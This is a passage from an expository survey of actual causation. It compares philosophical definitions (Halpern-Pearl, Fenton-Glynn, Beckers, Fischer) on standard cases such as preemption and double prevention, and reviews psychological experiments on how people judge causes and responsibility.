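- No part of the list that omits c leaves e open while allowing c's absence to guarantee e.

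The clause expresses Carolina Sartorio's principle that an event and its absence cannot both cause the same effect. If we keep only g, the arrival is undetermined, and not throwing the switch guarantees it, so throwing the switch no longer counts as a cause.

However, the third clause can also exclude a preempting cause. Suppose that in early preemption C needs help from another cell, H, to make D fire. The equation for D becomes d = c ∧ h, and the network has the same equations as the realistic switch, so C no longer counts as a cause. Real preempting causes generally need such help, as Suzy's throw needs good aim. Andreas and Guenther think that symmetry between the two paths is essential to switches, but cases of preemption can have it too.

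Their final definition also allows sets of events as causes, provided that every non-empty subset passes the second test with the same facts removed. They say it counts the pair as a cause in both overdetermination and conjunctive causation, but as stated it seems to do so only in overdetermination. In the conjunctive case, c guarantees e only if we have kept a, and a guarantees e only if we have kept c. If we keep both, e is no longer open.

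The table gives the verdicts on single events, using the two-cell models for overdetermination, the fuller early preemption network and the realistic switch.

| Case and candidate | Dependence | Production (Hall) | Beckers and Vennekens | Andreas and Guenther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination, either cause | no | yes | a cause | a cause |
| Early preemption, C | no | yes | not a cause if the backup is certain | a cause |
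| Late preemption, Suzy's throw | no | yes | a cause | a cause |
| Double prevention, Billy's shot | yes | no | a cause | a cause |
| Throwing the switch | no | yes | not a cause | not a cause |

Andreas and Guenther acknowledge that their account counts the needless antidote as a cause of survival, because the case has the same equations as overdetermination. They think their account needs a distinction between events and absences, not a ranking of defaults, but they do not develop that distinction in the paper.

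### One concept or several?

The columns for dependence and production conflict, which can suggest that a single definition is the wrong goal. Hall keeps both relations. Fischer distinguishes three concepts, each broader than the one before. A total cause passes the but-for test, a path-changing cause passes the modified definition's test on its own, and a contributing cause passes a test like the updated definition's.

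Fischer uses these concepts to explain why two causes of one effect can seem unequal. In the trumping case, the major's and the sergeant's orders are both contributing causes, but only the major's is a total cause. Similarly, the gang leader's shot is a total cause of the victim's death, while an obedient henchman's is only a contributing cause.

In another example, a lamp lights if two people set their switches to the same position, and the second person always copies the first. The second person's choice is a total cause of the light, but the first person's is only a path-changing cause, because the light depends on it only if we hold the second switch fixed.

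Fischer also argues that the distinction helps in deciding how to prevent an effect. Removing a total cause is enough, but removing a path-changing cause requires a second intervention to stop the backup, and each contributing cause needs its own intervention. In *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* (2024), Fischer adds that formal definitions help lawyers indirectly, by making explicit the causal assumptions they must defend.

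Using three concepts of causation does not remove the false positives, however. The odd switch in Weslake's lamp and the needless antidote still count as contributing causes, just as the henchman's shot does. Fischer handles far-fetched causes by restricting the variables or adding a normality condition, as defenders of a single definition also do.

Fischer objects to Hall with a case in which two lifeguards can save a drowning child only by going out together. The chief stays ashore in a storm, the assistant always does what the chief does, and the child drowns. The drowning depends on the chief's decision but not on the assistant's. On Hall's account, the assistant's staying ashore doesn't produce the drowning either, because it is an omission. Hall must therefore deny that it was a cause in any sense, which Fischer finds unintuitive.

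Preemption and double prevention can also occur together. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy pilot if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still does not produce the bombing, so the shot is a cause in neither of Hall's senses, even though it removed the threat to Suzy. The modified definition counts the shot as a cause if we hold fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire.

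Beckers and Vennekens present their definition as a compromise that makes Hall's two concepts of causation unnecessary. It counts overdetermining causes, even though the effect does not depend on them, as well as Billy's original shot, on which the effect does depend. It also counts the assistant lifeguard, whose staying ashore would have been enough for the child to drown. But it does this by allowing absences in a chain of production. Hall excludes them to keep production local and intrinsic, so the compromise gives up the features that led him to separate the two concepts. The definition also denies that Billy's shot is a cause when the second escort is certain to succeed.

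Hall had abandoned the two-concept view by 2007, when he proposed the reductions based on defaults. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main theories completely reduces causation to something else, but that some help distinguish useful concepts, including total, contributing and actual causes.

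## What if chance decides the outcome?

The definitions so far mostly apply to models whose equations fix every outcome, but many causes only make their effects more likely. For example, bombarding an unstable atom with neutrons raises the chance that it will decay within an hour. If the atom does decay, we may well say the bombardment caused it. But the bombardment fails the but-for test, because the atom might have decayed without it.

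The obvious replacement is to require a cause to raise the probability of its effect. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) traces this principle to Reichenbach and points out that it does not distinguish cause from effect, because whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C. Under this principle, a barometer reading is also a cause of the storm that follows. Fenton-Glynn avoids both problems by comparing P(E | do(C = 1)) with P(E | do(C = 0)), the probabilities E would have if an intervention set C to 1 or to 0. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not make a storm more likely. If every probability is 0 or 1, requiring the first to exceed the second amounts to the but-for test.

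### A cause that lowers the probability

Fenton-Glynn adds probabilities to his story of the two mafia bosses. If Corleone gives his order, Sonny shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills the police chief with probability 0.5. Barzini's man Turk can shoot only if Sonny does not, because the chief is rushed to safety after any shot. In that case Turk shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills the chief with probability 0.9. Both bosses give their orders, and Sonny shoots and kills the chief.

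| Orders given | Calculation | Chance that the chief dies |
|---|---|---|
| Both (actual) | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.531 |
| Only Barzini's | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Only Corleone's | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |

Corleone's order caused the death, but it lowered the chance of death from 0.81 to 0.531 because it replaced a good gunman with a poor one. Barzini's order raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531, although Turk never fired. The but-for test only missed causes in the deterministic cases, but here the probability test both misses the cause and wrongly counts Barzini's backup order as one.

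### Fenton-Glynn's definition

The Halpern-Pearl clauses do not work here as they stand. AC2(a) requires the chief to survive if neither man shoots, but he might have a heart attack. AC2(b) requires Corleone's order to guarantee the death, but Sonny might miss. Fenton-Glynn keeps the division of the variables into Z and W and replaces both clauses with comparisons of probability:

- **PC2(a).** P(φ | do(X = x, W = w)) > P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w)). With W set to w, the candidate cause makes the effect more likely than the alternative x′ does.
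- **PC2(b).** For every subset Z′ of Z, P(φ | do(X = x, W = w, Z′ = z*)) is also greater than the right-hand side of PC2(a). The effect remains more likely even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

To test whether Corleone's order caused the death, we hold fixed that Turk did not shoot. The chance of death is then 0.45 with the order and almost 0 without it, so PC2(a) holds. Setting Sonny's shot to its actual value raises the chance of death with the order to 0.5, so PC2(b) holds too.

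To test whether Barzini's order caused the death, we suppose that Sonny did not shoot. The chance of death is then 0.81 with the order and almost 0 without it. But Turk did not actually shoot, and when we hold that fixed too, the chance of death with the order also falls to almost 0, so the order fails PC2(b).

A chancy process can also stop without anything interrupting it, which Schaffer calls fizzling. Suppose both bosses give their orders but neither gunman happens to shoot, and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. Both orders still pass PC2(a), which compares the same probabilities as before, but they fail PC2(b), because returning the relevant gunman to his actual state removes the difference in probability. If instead Sonny fails to shoot and Turk then kills the chief, Barzini's order passes both clauses and Corleone's fails PC2(b).

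Fenton-Glynn contrasts this with an account by Charles Twardy and Kevin Korb, who return variables to their original probabilities instead of their actual values. Their account treats Corleone's order as relevant to the death even when neither man shoots, but fails to treat Barzini's order as relevant when Turk kills the chief. The probabilities are the same in all these stories, so a test that uses only probabilities cannot show which process ran to completion.

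Fenton-Glynn's own test needs a variable for each step at which a process might fail. Suppose Sonny shoots and misses, and the chief has a heart attack at that moment. If the model has a variable only for whether Sonny shot, Corleone's order still passes PC2(b) and wrongly counts as a cause. Adding a variable for whether the bullet hit fixes this, as adding BH did for Billy's rock. Because PC2(b) follows the original version of AC2(b), the definition also still counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the prisoner's death.

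When there are more than two options, the verdict can also depend on which alternative we compare with the actual choice. Suppose that a patient's chance of recovery is 0.1 with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Under PC2, the two doses are a cause because they gave the patient a better chance than no medicine. Fenton-Glynn prefers to name the alternative, so that giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not.

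### Equations with more than one possible outcome

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) represents chance without probabilities by letting an equation give a set of possible values instead of a single value. If Suzy's aim is unreliable, for instance, SH can be 0 or 1 when she throws and must be 0 when she does not.

These models need a rule for counterfactuals because an intervention no longer has a unique result. Under Beckers's rule, an equation keeps its actual output if its inputs stay the same, but its output may be any value the equation allows if they change. Suppose a patient receives one of two treatments, each of which sometimes works, and does not recover. The rule implies that the patient might have recovered with the other treatment. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) uses essentially the same models with a different rule,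 and suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's.

In this setting, an effect depends on a cause if the effect *might* not have occurred without the cause. This settles the mafia case. Without Corleone's order, Turk would have shot and might have missed, so the chief might have lived. Without Barzini's order, Sonny would still have shot and Turk still would not have, so the equation for the chief's death would have had the same inputs and he would still have died. Only Corleone's order is a cause, even though it made the death less likely.

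A perfectly reliable backup requires a further step. In his 2025 definition, Beckers sets the backup aside by removing arrows from the graph. When we remove the arrow from one variable to another, the second variable's equation must allow every value it could have had for any value of the first. There are two restrictions:

- Removing an arrow must leave no other path between the two variables.
- The remaining inputs, at their actual values, must still guarantee the variable's actual value.

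An event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in the original model or in what Beckers calls a structural simplification of it.

In the refined rock-throwing model, we can remove the arrow from BH to BS, because Suzy's hit guarantees the shattering. The bottle now shatters if her rock hits, and may or may not shatter if it doesn't. Without her throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause.

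We cannot set Suzy's rock aside in the same way. Removing the arrow from SH to BS breaks the first restriction, because SH still affects BS through BH. Removing the arrow from SH to BH breaks the second, because Billy's throw does not guarantee that his rock fails to hit. We can remove the arrows that lead from Billy's throw, but that disconnects his throw from the shattering. His throw is therefore not a cause.

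The simplified model avoids supposing that Billy's accurate rock misses an intact bottle. But it makes another odd supposition, that if Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits the bottle and may not break it.

The new definition agrees with Beckers's 2021 definition on every example in the 2021 paper. It does better in a case where Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model has a variable for Suzy's accuracy, her not throwing is a cause under the 2021 definition but not under the new one.

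### Why set the backup aside?

Beckers complains that most authors ask how to ignore a backup cause but not why anyone should. His answer concerns how we learn causal structure. In a deterministic world, a researcher who could perform every possible experiment once in every context would learn the whole model. If outcomes can vary by chance, the researcher must also assume that the experiments have produced every possible outcome.

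If a patient may or may not recover under either treatment, the possible outcomes are the same as if the treatment had no effect, so experiments that reveal only the possible outcomes cannot show whether the graph should have an arrow from treatment to recovery. A true counterfactual about one patient could show this, because Beckers proves that if Y depends on X, the graph must have a path from X to Y.

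He suggests treating the simplest model that fits the experiments as the default and its structural simplifications as less plausible alternatives. The alternatives have fewer causal connections but allow more outcomes. "X = x caused Y = y" then means that Y depends on X in at least one of these models. If none of them has a path from X to Y, the claim refutes them all.

This argument gives a reason to consider models without the backup, while most other definitions give none. But it assumes perfect interventions and sets aside all statistical problems. It also does not explain how the researcher could learn that one event caused another without already knowing the structure, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared with the other treatment. Beckers leaves a version with probabilities to future work.

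### Scoring a cause over many witnesses

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give each factor a score instead of only classifying it as a cause or not. In their main example, a bank checks the credit records of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have gotten her the loan. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she would have received it as a man. Her gender is therefore a cause under the modified definition, and her credit is not.

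In the version with chance, the bank checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and rejects anyone it does not check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5 per cent of the time, and a woman who passes gets one 90 per cent of the time. Pearl's "probability of necessity and sufficiency" is the chance that a factor's actual value would produce the outcome and the alternative would not. For Alice, this is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for gender and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for credit, which wrongly ranks credit above gender.

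Urbaniak and colleagues estimate their score by repeating four steps:

1. Draw values for the chance factors.
2. Draw a set of factors to change and a set of witness variables to hold fixed.
3. Run the model twice with the same chance factors and witnesses, once with the chosen factors at their actual values and once with alternative values.
4. Record whether the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not.

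A factor's score is the average over all draws, counting draws that leave the factor unchanged as 0. The modified definition requires only that at least one witness reveal a dependence, whereas the score reflects how often the drawn witnesses do. The table gives the scores for Alice, with the failed credit check as the only possible witness.

| Factor | Pearl's measure | New score, no witness | New score, with witness |
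|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Credit | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.199 |

Only the last column ranks gender first. The new scores are two-thirds of what the paper's definition implies, because the calculation double-counts the chance of drawing the factor. Correcting this gives 0.394 and 0.298 in the last column and does not change the order.

Urbaniak and colleagues also tested the score on an artificial model that combines overdetermination, preemption, a simple linear cause and an irrelevant variable. They specified ten comparisons that a good score should get right, such as ranking an active cause above a preempted one, and the score passed all ten. The threshold for passing was about 0.151, their estimate of the sampling noise, so a pass shows that a difference is real but not necessarily large.

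In a separate test with a 60-minute limit, an exact search for actual causes timed out at about 17 variables, while sampling reached between 73 and 145. Sampling attributed at least 85 per cent of cases correctly up to about 60 variables according to one passage of the paper and up to 89 according to another.

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause under the modified definition. In practice, sampling can miss a cause that only a rare witness reveals. They deliberately depart from the modified definition by giving preempted causes a small positive score. They justify giving Alice's credit such a score because there was a 20 per cent chance that the bank would have checked it.

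But that chance explains only a small part of the score. Nearly four-fifths of it comes from draws in which the bank would not have checked her, so better credit could not have helped unless her gender changed too. Under the modified definition, the pair is not a cause because it is not minimal, since changing her gender is enough when we hold the check fixed. Her credit is also not a cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition. She did not in fact fail a check, and setting that variable back to its actual value removes any difference her credit could make.

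## Do people judge these cases as the definitions do?

People who propose definitions mostly rely on their own judgments of the test cases. Beckers observes that one wrong verdict on a standard example is considered enough to disqualify a definition. Psychologists have asked people with no theory to defend to judge some of these cases.

Most people agree with the definitions on late preemption. *Cause and Burn* cites three studies, published between 1982 and 2011, as evidence that people tend to say Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's did not.

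It is less clear why people judge this way. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) reviews two experiments with conflicting results. In 2003, David Mandel asked people what would have had to be different to undo an outcome, and they picked events that were necessary for it. When he asked what caused the outcome, they picked events that were sufficient in the circumstances. Suzy's throw was sufficient but not necessary, so this finding fits the verdict on preemption.

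In the other experiment, published by Chang in 2009, a toy train runs into a house of cards. An agent either pushes the train or opens a gate that would have blocked it, and in some versions a second train approaches from the other side and would have knocked the cards down anyway. Participants rated the agent's action much higher as a cause when the cards would otherwise have stayed up. It made no difference whether the agent pushed the train or opened the gate. Opening the gate is double prevention, so these participants did not draw Hall's distinction between producing an effect and removing an obstacle to it.

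### Normal and abnormal causes

Chang's result suggests that people rate an overdetermining cause lower than a necessary one. But ratings also depend on how normal the cause is. In one story, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none when she needs to write down an important message. If only assistants may take pens, people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. If professors may take them too, people are less inclined to say so. Rarity does not explain this, because people still tended to name the professor and not the assistant in another version where professors always took pens and assistants never did.

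Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) compared the two structures in *Normality and actual causal strength*. For their first experiment, they recruited 480 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 426 who passed two comprehension questions. Each person read one version of one of four stories. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Depending on the version, the detector needs two people or only one, and Billy is or is not supposed to be there. Participants rated their agreement with "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7.

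A second experiment used events that were likely or unlikely instead of permitted or forbidden. It had another 480 people, of whom 370 passed. The table gives the average ratings.

| Factor rated | Outcome needs both factors | Either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |

People rated an abnormal factor as more of a cause when the outcome needed both factors, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal inflation. They rated it as less of a cause when either factor was enough. This "abnormal deflation" was a new finding, and the smaller of the two effects. In the first experiment, breaking the rule accounted for about 27 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings when both factors were needed, and about 5 per cent when either was enough.

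The ratings in the first row fit poorly with every definition covered so far. When the detector needs two people, Billy's entry is a but-for cause, and all three Halpern-Pearl definitions count it as a cause, but its average rating was below 4, the midpoint of the scale. When one person is enough, his entry fails the but-for test, yet people rated it higher. If the modified definition implies any order, it implies the opposite one, because it treats each overdetermining event as only part of a cause.

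### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues explain the pattern with a guess about how people reach such judgments. Someone who wonders whether C caused E imagines possible situations, and imagines normal ones more often. If C is absent from the imagined situation, the person checks whether C was necessary, that is, whether E would have failed to occur. If C is present, the person checks whether C was sufficient for E even if other conditions had varied. The strength of C is the share of checks that succeed:

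strength of C = P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency

Here P reflects both how common an event is and how proper it is. Earlier studies support combining the two, because people asked to imagine an alternative tend to mention possibilities that are frequent or that they consider right.

Let A be the other factor, and suppose that both A and C occurred. If the outcome E needs both, C has necessity 1, because E would not occur with A alone. Its sufficiency is P(A), because C brings about E only when A is also present. The strength of C is therefore 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A). If either factor is enough, C has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1, so its strength is P(C).

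In an example from a 2015 study by Kominsky and colleagues, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice. He needs a dice total above 2 in some versions (probability 35/36) and above 11 in others (probability 1/36). Depending on the version, he wins only if both the coin and the dice succeed, or if at least one does. In every version, the coin lands heads and he rolls a 12, so both succeed.

| Factor and rule for winning | Strength if the roll was likely to succeed | Strength if it was unlikely to |
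|---|---|---|
| Coin, both needed | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Coin, either enough | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dice, both needed | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Dice, either enough | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Kominsky and colleagues had asked people whether Alex won because of the coin. When he needed both the coin flip and the dice roll to win, people were less inclined to say so if the dice roll was unlikely to succeed. When either was enough, the odds on the dice made no difference to what they said about the coin. These results are the first two rows, and the last two correspond to inflation and deflation.

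Older measures of causal strength do not capture the whole pattern. Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency for C equals P(A) when the outcome needs both factors and 1 − P(A) when either is enough. It does not depend on P(C), so it cannot explain why the abnormality of C matters. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by normality also has trouble with deflation. If either factor is enough, the witness for each is the same situation, in which neither occurs, so the two must rank equally. But in the experiments, a factor's own abnormality lowered its rating and left the other factor's rating unchanged.

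Experiments so far support only the direction of the measure's predictions. The measure assigns almost no strength (0.03 in the example) to an unlikely factor that was sufficient by itself, but participants in the second experiment gave such factors an average rating of 3.89 out of 7. Icard and colleagues also did not test whether people actually sample imagined situations. Applying the measure to preemption requires a rule about which variables to hold fixed when testing necessity, and they leave that choice open, so the measure cannot yet be used to choose between the definitions in cases where they disagree.

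Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, tested the measure against a rival and controlled for what the people in the stories knew. Their first experiment favoured the measure. In their second, the causes only made the outcome probable, and how common an action was no longer influenced the ratings. This conflicts with the formula when the outcome needs both factors, because uncertainty about the outcome lowers the sufficiency of C but leaves its necessity at 1, so the normality of C should matter more.

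### Responsibility in teams

In other experiments, participants judge how responsible someone is. Most of these experiments test Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is again the number of changes needed to make someone's contribution decisive. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews two studies of team games and adds a third.

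In one game, four players each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Under one rule the team won if every estimate was within 2 of the correct number, and under another if at least one was exactly right. Participants rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. When several players' results overdetermined a win or loss, a player's ratings fell as k rose, where k is the number of other players' results that would have to change before that player's result made a difference. This pattern fits the responsibility measure better than a plain but-for test. But participants also blamed a player more for being off by 4 than for being off by 3, although both errors exceeded the limit of 2.

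Ratings might also fall as k rises because people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado ruled this out with two less symmetrical challenges. To win the first, players C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. To win the second, D had to succeed, along with either C or both A and B. The table gives A's degree of responsibility for a loss.

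| Who failed | First challenge | Second challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Everyone except B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Everyone except C | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Three players failed in each of the last two rows, so dividing the blame equally among them would give A the same amount every time. Participants instead blamed A more when C succeeded in the first challenge and when B succeeded in the second, as the measure predicts. The measure does not predict that participants would blame C and D more than A and B when everyone failed the first challenge, since it takes two changes to make any of the four decisive.

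Lagnado and colleagues concluded that people also consider how critical a player was before anyone played. Under their simple rule, a player without whom the team cannot win has criticality 1, and players who can substitute for one another share it equally. They asked 40 people to rate how critical player A was in various challenges and then how responsible A was for the result. The rule's values had a correlation of 0.97 with the criticality ratings.

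Both considerations affected responsibility ratings. When the structure of the challenge stayed the same, A's average rating was 48 if two changes would have made A decisive, 58 if one would have, and 82 or 90 if A was already decisive. When one change would have made A decisive, the average rating was 25 if A was less critical and 66 if A was more critical.

The two considerations can also conflict. Suppose everyone on the team fails. If a single success would have won the game, each failure was a but-for cause of the loss. If everyone had to succeed, the loss was overdetermined and each player's degree of responsibility is lower, but participants held A more responsible in this second case. For wins, the ratings matched the measure, and A got more credit if the team had needed every success.

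These results support the idea that causal contribution comes in degrees more strongly than they support this particular measure of it. Across all the challenges, the degree of responsibility correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and a plain but-for test at 0.74. Adding criticality raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.89. The evidence for counting changes comes from the comparisons where A was not decisive, since the but-for test would give A no responsibility there.

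### Colliding balls

Written stories usually have to tell readers what would have happened otherwise. Gerstenberg and colleagues avoided this by showing people videos of colliding billiard balls and asking to what extent one ball caused another to go through a gate. Viewers had to work out for themselves where the second ball would have gone without the collision.

The *counterfactual simulation model* assumes that they do this by running an approximate physical simulation in their heads. The computer version removes a ball from the scene and adds random noise to the target's path from the moment of the missing collision. It first asks whether removing the candidate ball would have changed exactly where and when the target went in. If not, the candidate is not a cause. Otherwise, four further tests determine how much of a cause it was:

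- **Whether.** Would the target have missed the gate without the candidate?
- **How.** Would a slight shift in the candidate's starting position have changed exactly where or when the target went in?
- **Sufficient.** With all other candidates removed, would the outcome have depended on this one?
- **Robust.** With the other candidates slightly shifted, would the outcome still have depended on this one?

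The predicted rating is a weighted sum of the four test results. The researchers fit the weights to participants' answers, so the model can account for differences in how much people care about each test. The table shows the model's values for clips that match the patterns in this literature. The values are probabilities because of the noise.

| Clip and ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Robust |
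|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation, each ball | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Overdetermination, each ball | 0.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Preemption, ball that hits | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Preemption, backup ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double prevention, ball that removes the threat | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The test for sufficiency assumes that the other cause was absent, as the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions do. The tests for "whether" and "how" roughly match Hall's dependence and production, but they contribute to a single judgment instead of defining two kinds of cause.

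Beckers and Vennekens suggest that people call a preempting event a cause because they doubt that the backup would have worked. The model allows for this doubt, which is why the "whether" value in the preemption row is 0.2 and not 0. But the ball that hits would score the maximum on two other tests even if the backup were certain to succeed.

In the first main experiment, people gave very different causal ratings to paired clips that showed the same events but differed in what would have happened without the candidate cause. An account based only on the actual process cannot explain that difference. In the second experiment, which used several candidate causes, the model matched the ratings better than a rival based only on features of what actually happened. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes his later applications of the approach to omissions and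 to judgments about people.

The model's first test describes the effect very finely. Lewis rejected this approach as a definition of causation because it admits too many causes, but that matters less here because an event that passes the test can still receive a low rating. The test fails in trumping cases, such as the one with the major and the sergeant. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model would have to remove several causes at once to handle such cases.

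### What can such judgments settle?

In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and colleagues objected to testing definitions on examples. As Lagnado and colleagues summarise the argument, each new counterexample leads to a more complicated definition, but all the examples come from a tiny fraction of the possible causal structures. If every variable has two values, an effect with two inputs can have 16 different equations. With five inputs, as in the vote on the ranch round-up, there are more than four billion, and nobody has intuitions about most of them. Glymour and colleagues also showed that adding variables to simple cases creates puzzles on which existing definitions disagree. They pointed out that people's judgments can depend on a system's earlier state, which the values in a model do not record.

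Lagnado and colleagues accept this as a criticism of the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. They think it matters less for psychology, where a theory can state general principles and allow for context and differences between people.

The natural reply to Glymour and colleagues is that a definition of the ordinary concept has to match ordinary judgments, because there is nothing else for it to get right. *Following the FAD* takes this view. It argues that the updated Halpern-Pearl definition, Hitchcock's 2007 account and Halpern and Hitchcock's normality-based account all aim to match what untrained people say, and it reports evidence that all three fail on several variations of one simple scenario. To fix this, it proposes that when ordinary people say someone caused an outcome, they mean something close to "is responsible for it". With this change, it argues, the last two accounts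 fit the cases.

Abnormal deflation is a problem for that remedy. If people's causal judgments followed blame, they should rate a rule-breaker as more of a cause in both structures, but they rated the rule-breaker lower when either person's action alone was enough. Icard and colleagues allow that blame may play some part. In their first experiment, inflation was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for it.

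Hall treats intuitions as fallible guides. His argument that Billy's distant shot did not produce the bombing relied as much on general principles, such as locality, as on intuitions about the case. On this view, a good theory can overrule a judgment about a particular case, especially a hesitant one. It is hard to say what makes a theory good enough to do so, if not its fit with other judgments.

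People who disagree that "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" may mean only that Billy was not the cause most worth mentioning. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes evidence that listeners who know which of two factors was abnormal can infer, from the one a speaker cites, whether the outcome needed both. A speaker who knows this has a reason to cite one factor over the other even if both were causes. The Halpern-Pearl definitions are meant to determine what counts as a cause at all, so a low rating for a but-for cause is weak evidence against them.

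The experiments are therefore most useful where people's answers are nearly unanimous, as with Billy's late rock. They are much less useful for deciding whether each of two overdetermining events is a cause or only the pair is. Icard and colleagues asked about one factor at a time, and ratings near the middle of the scale are consistent with either answer. A direct test would also ask whether Billy and Suzy *together* set off the detector. None of these experiments used the needless antidote or the contrived poisoning, and much of the argument for adding defaults depends on those cases.
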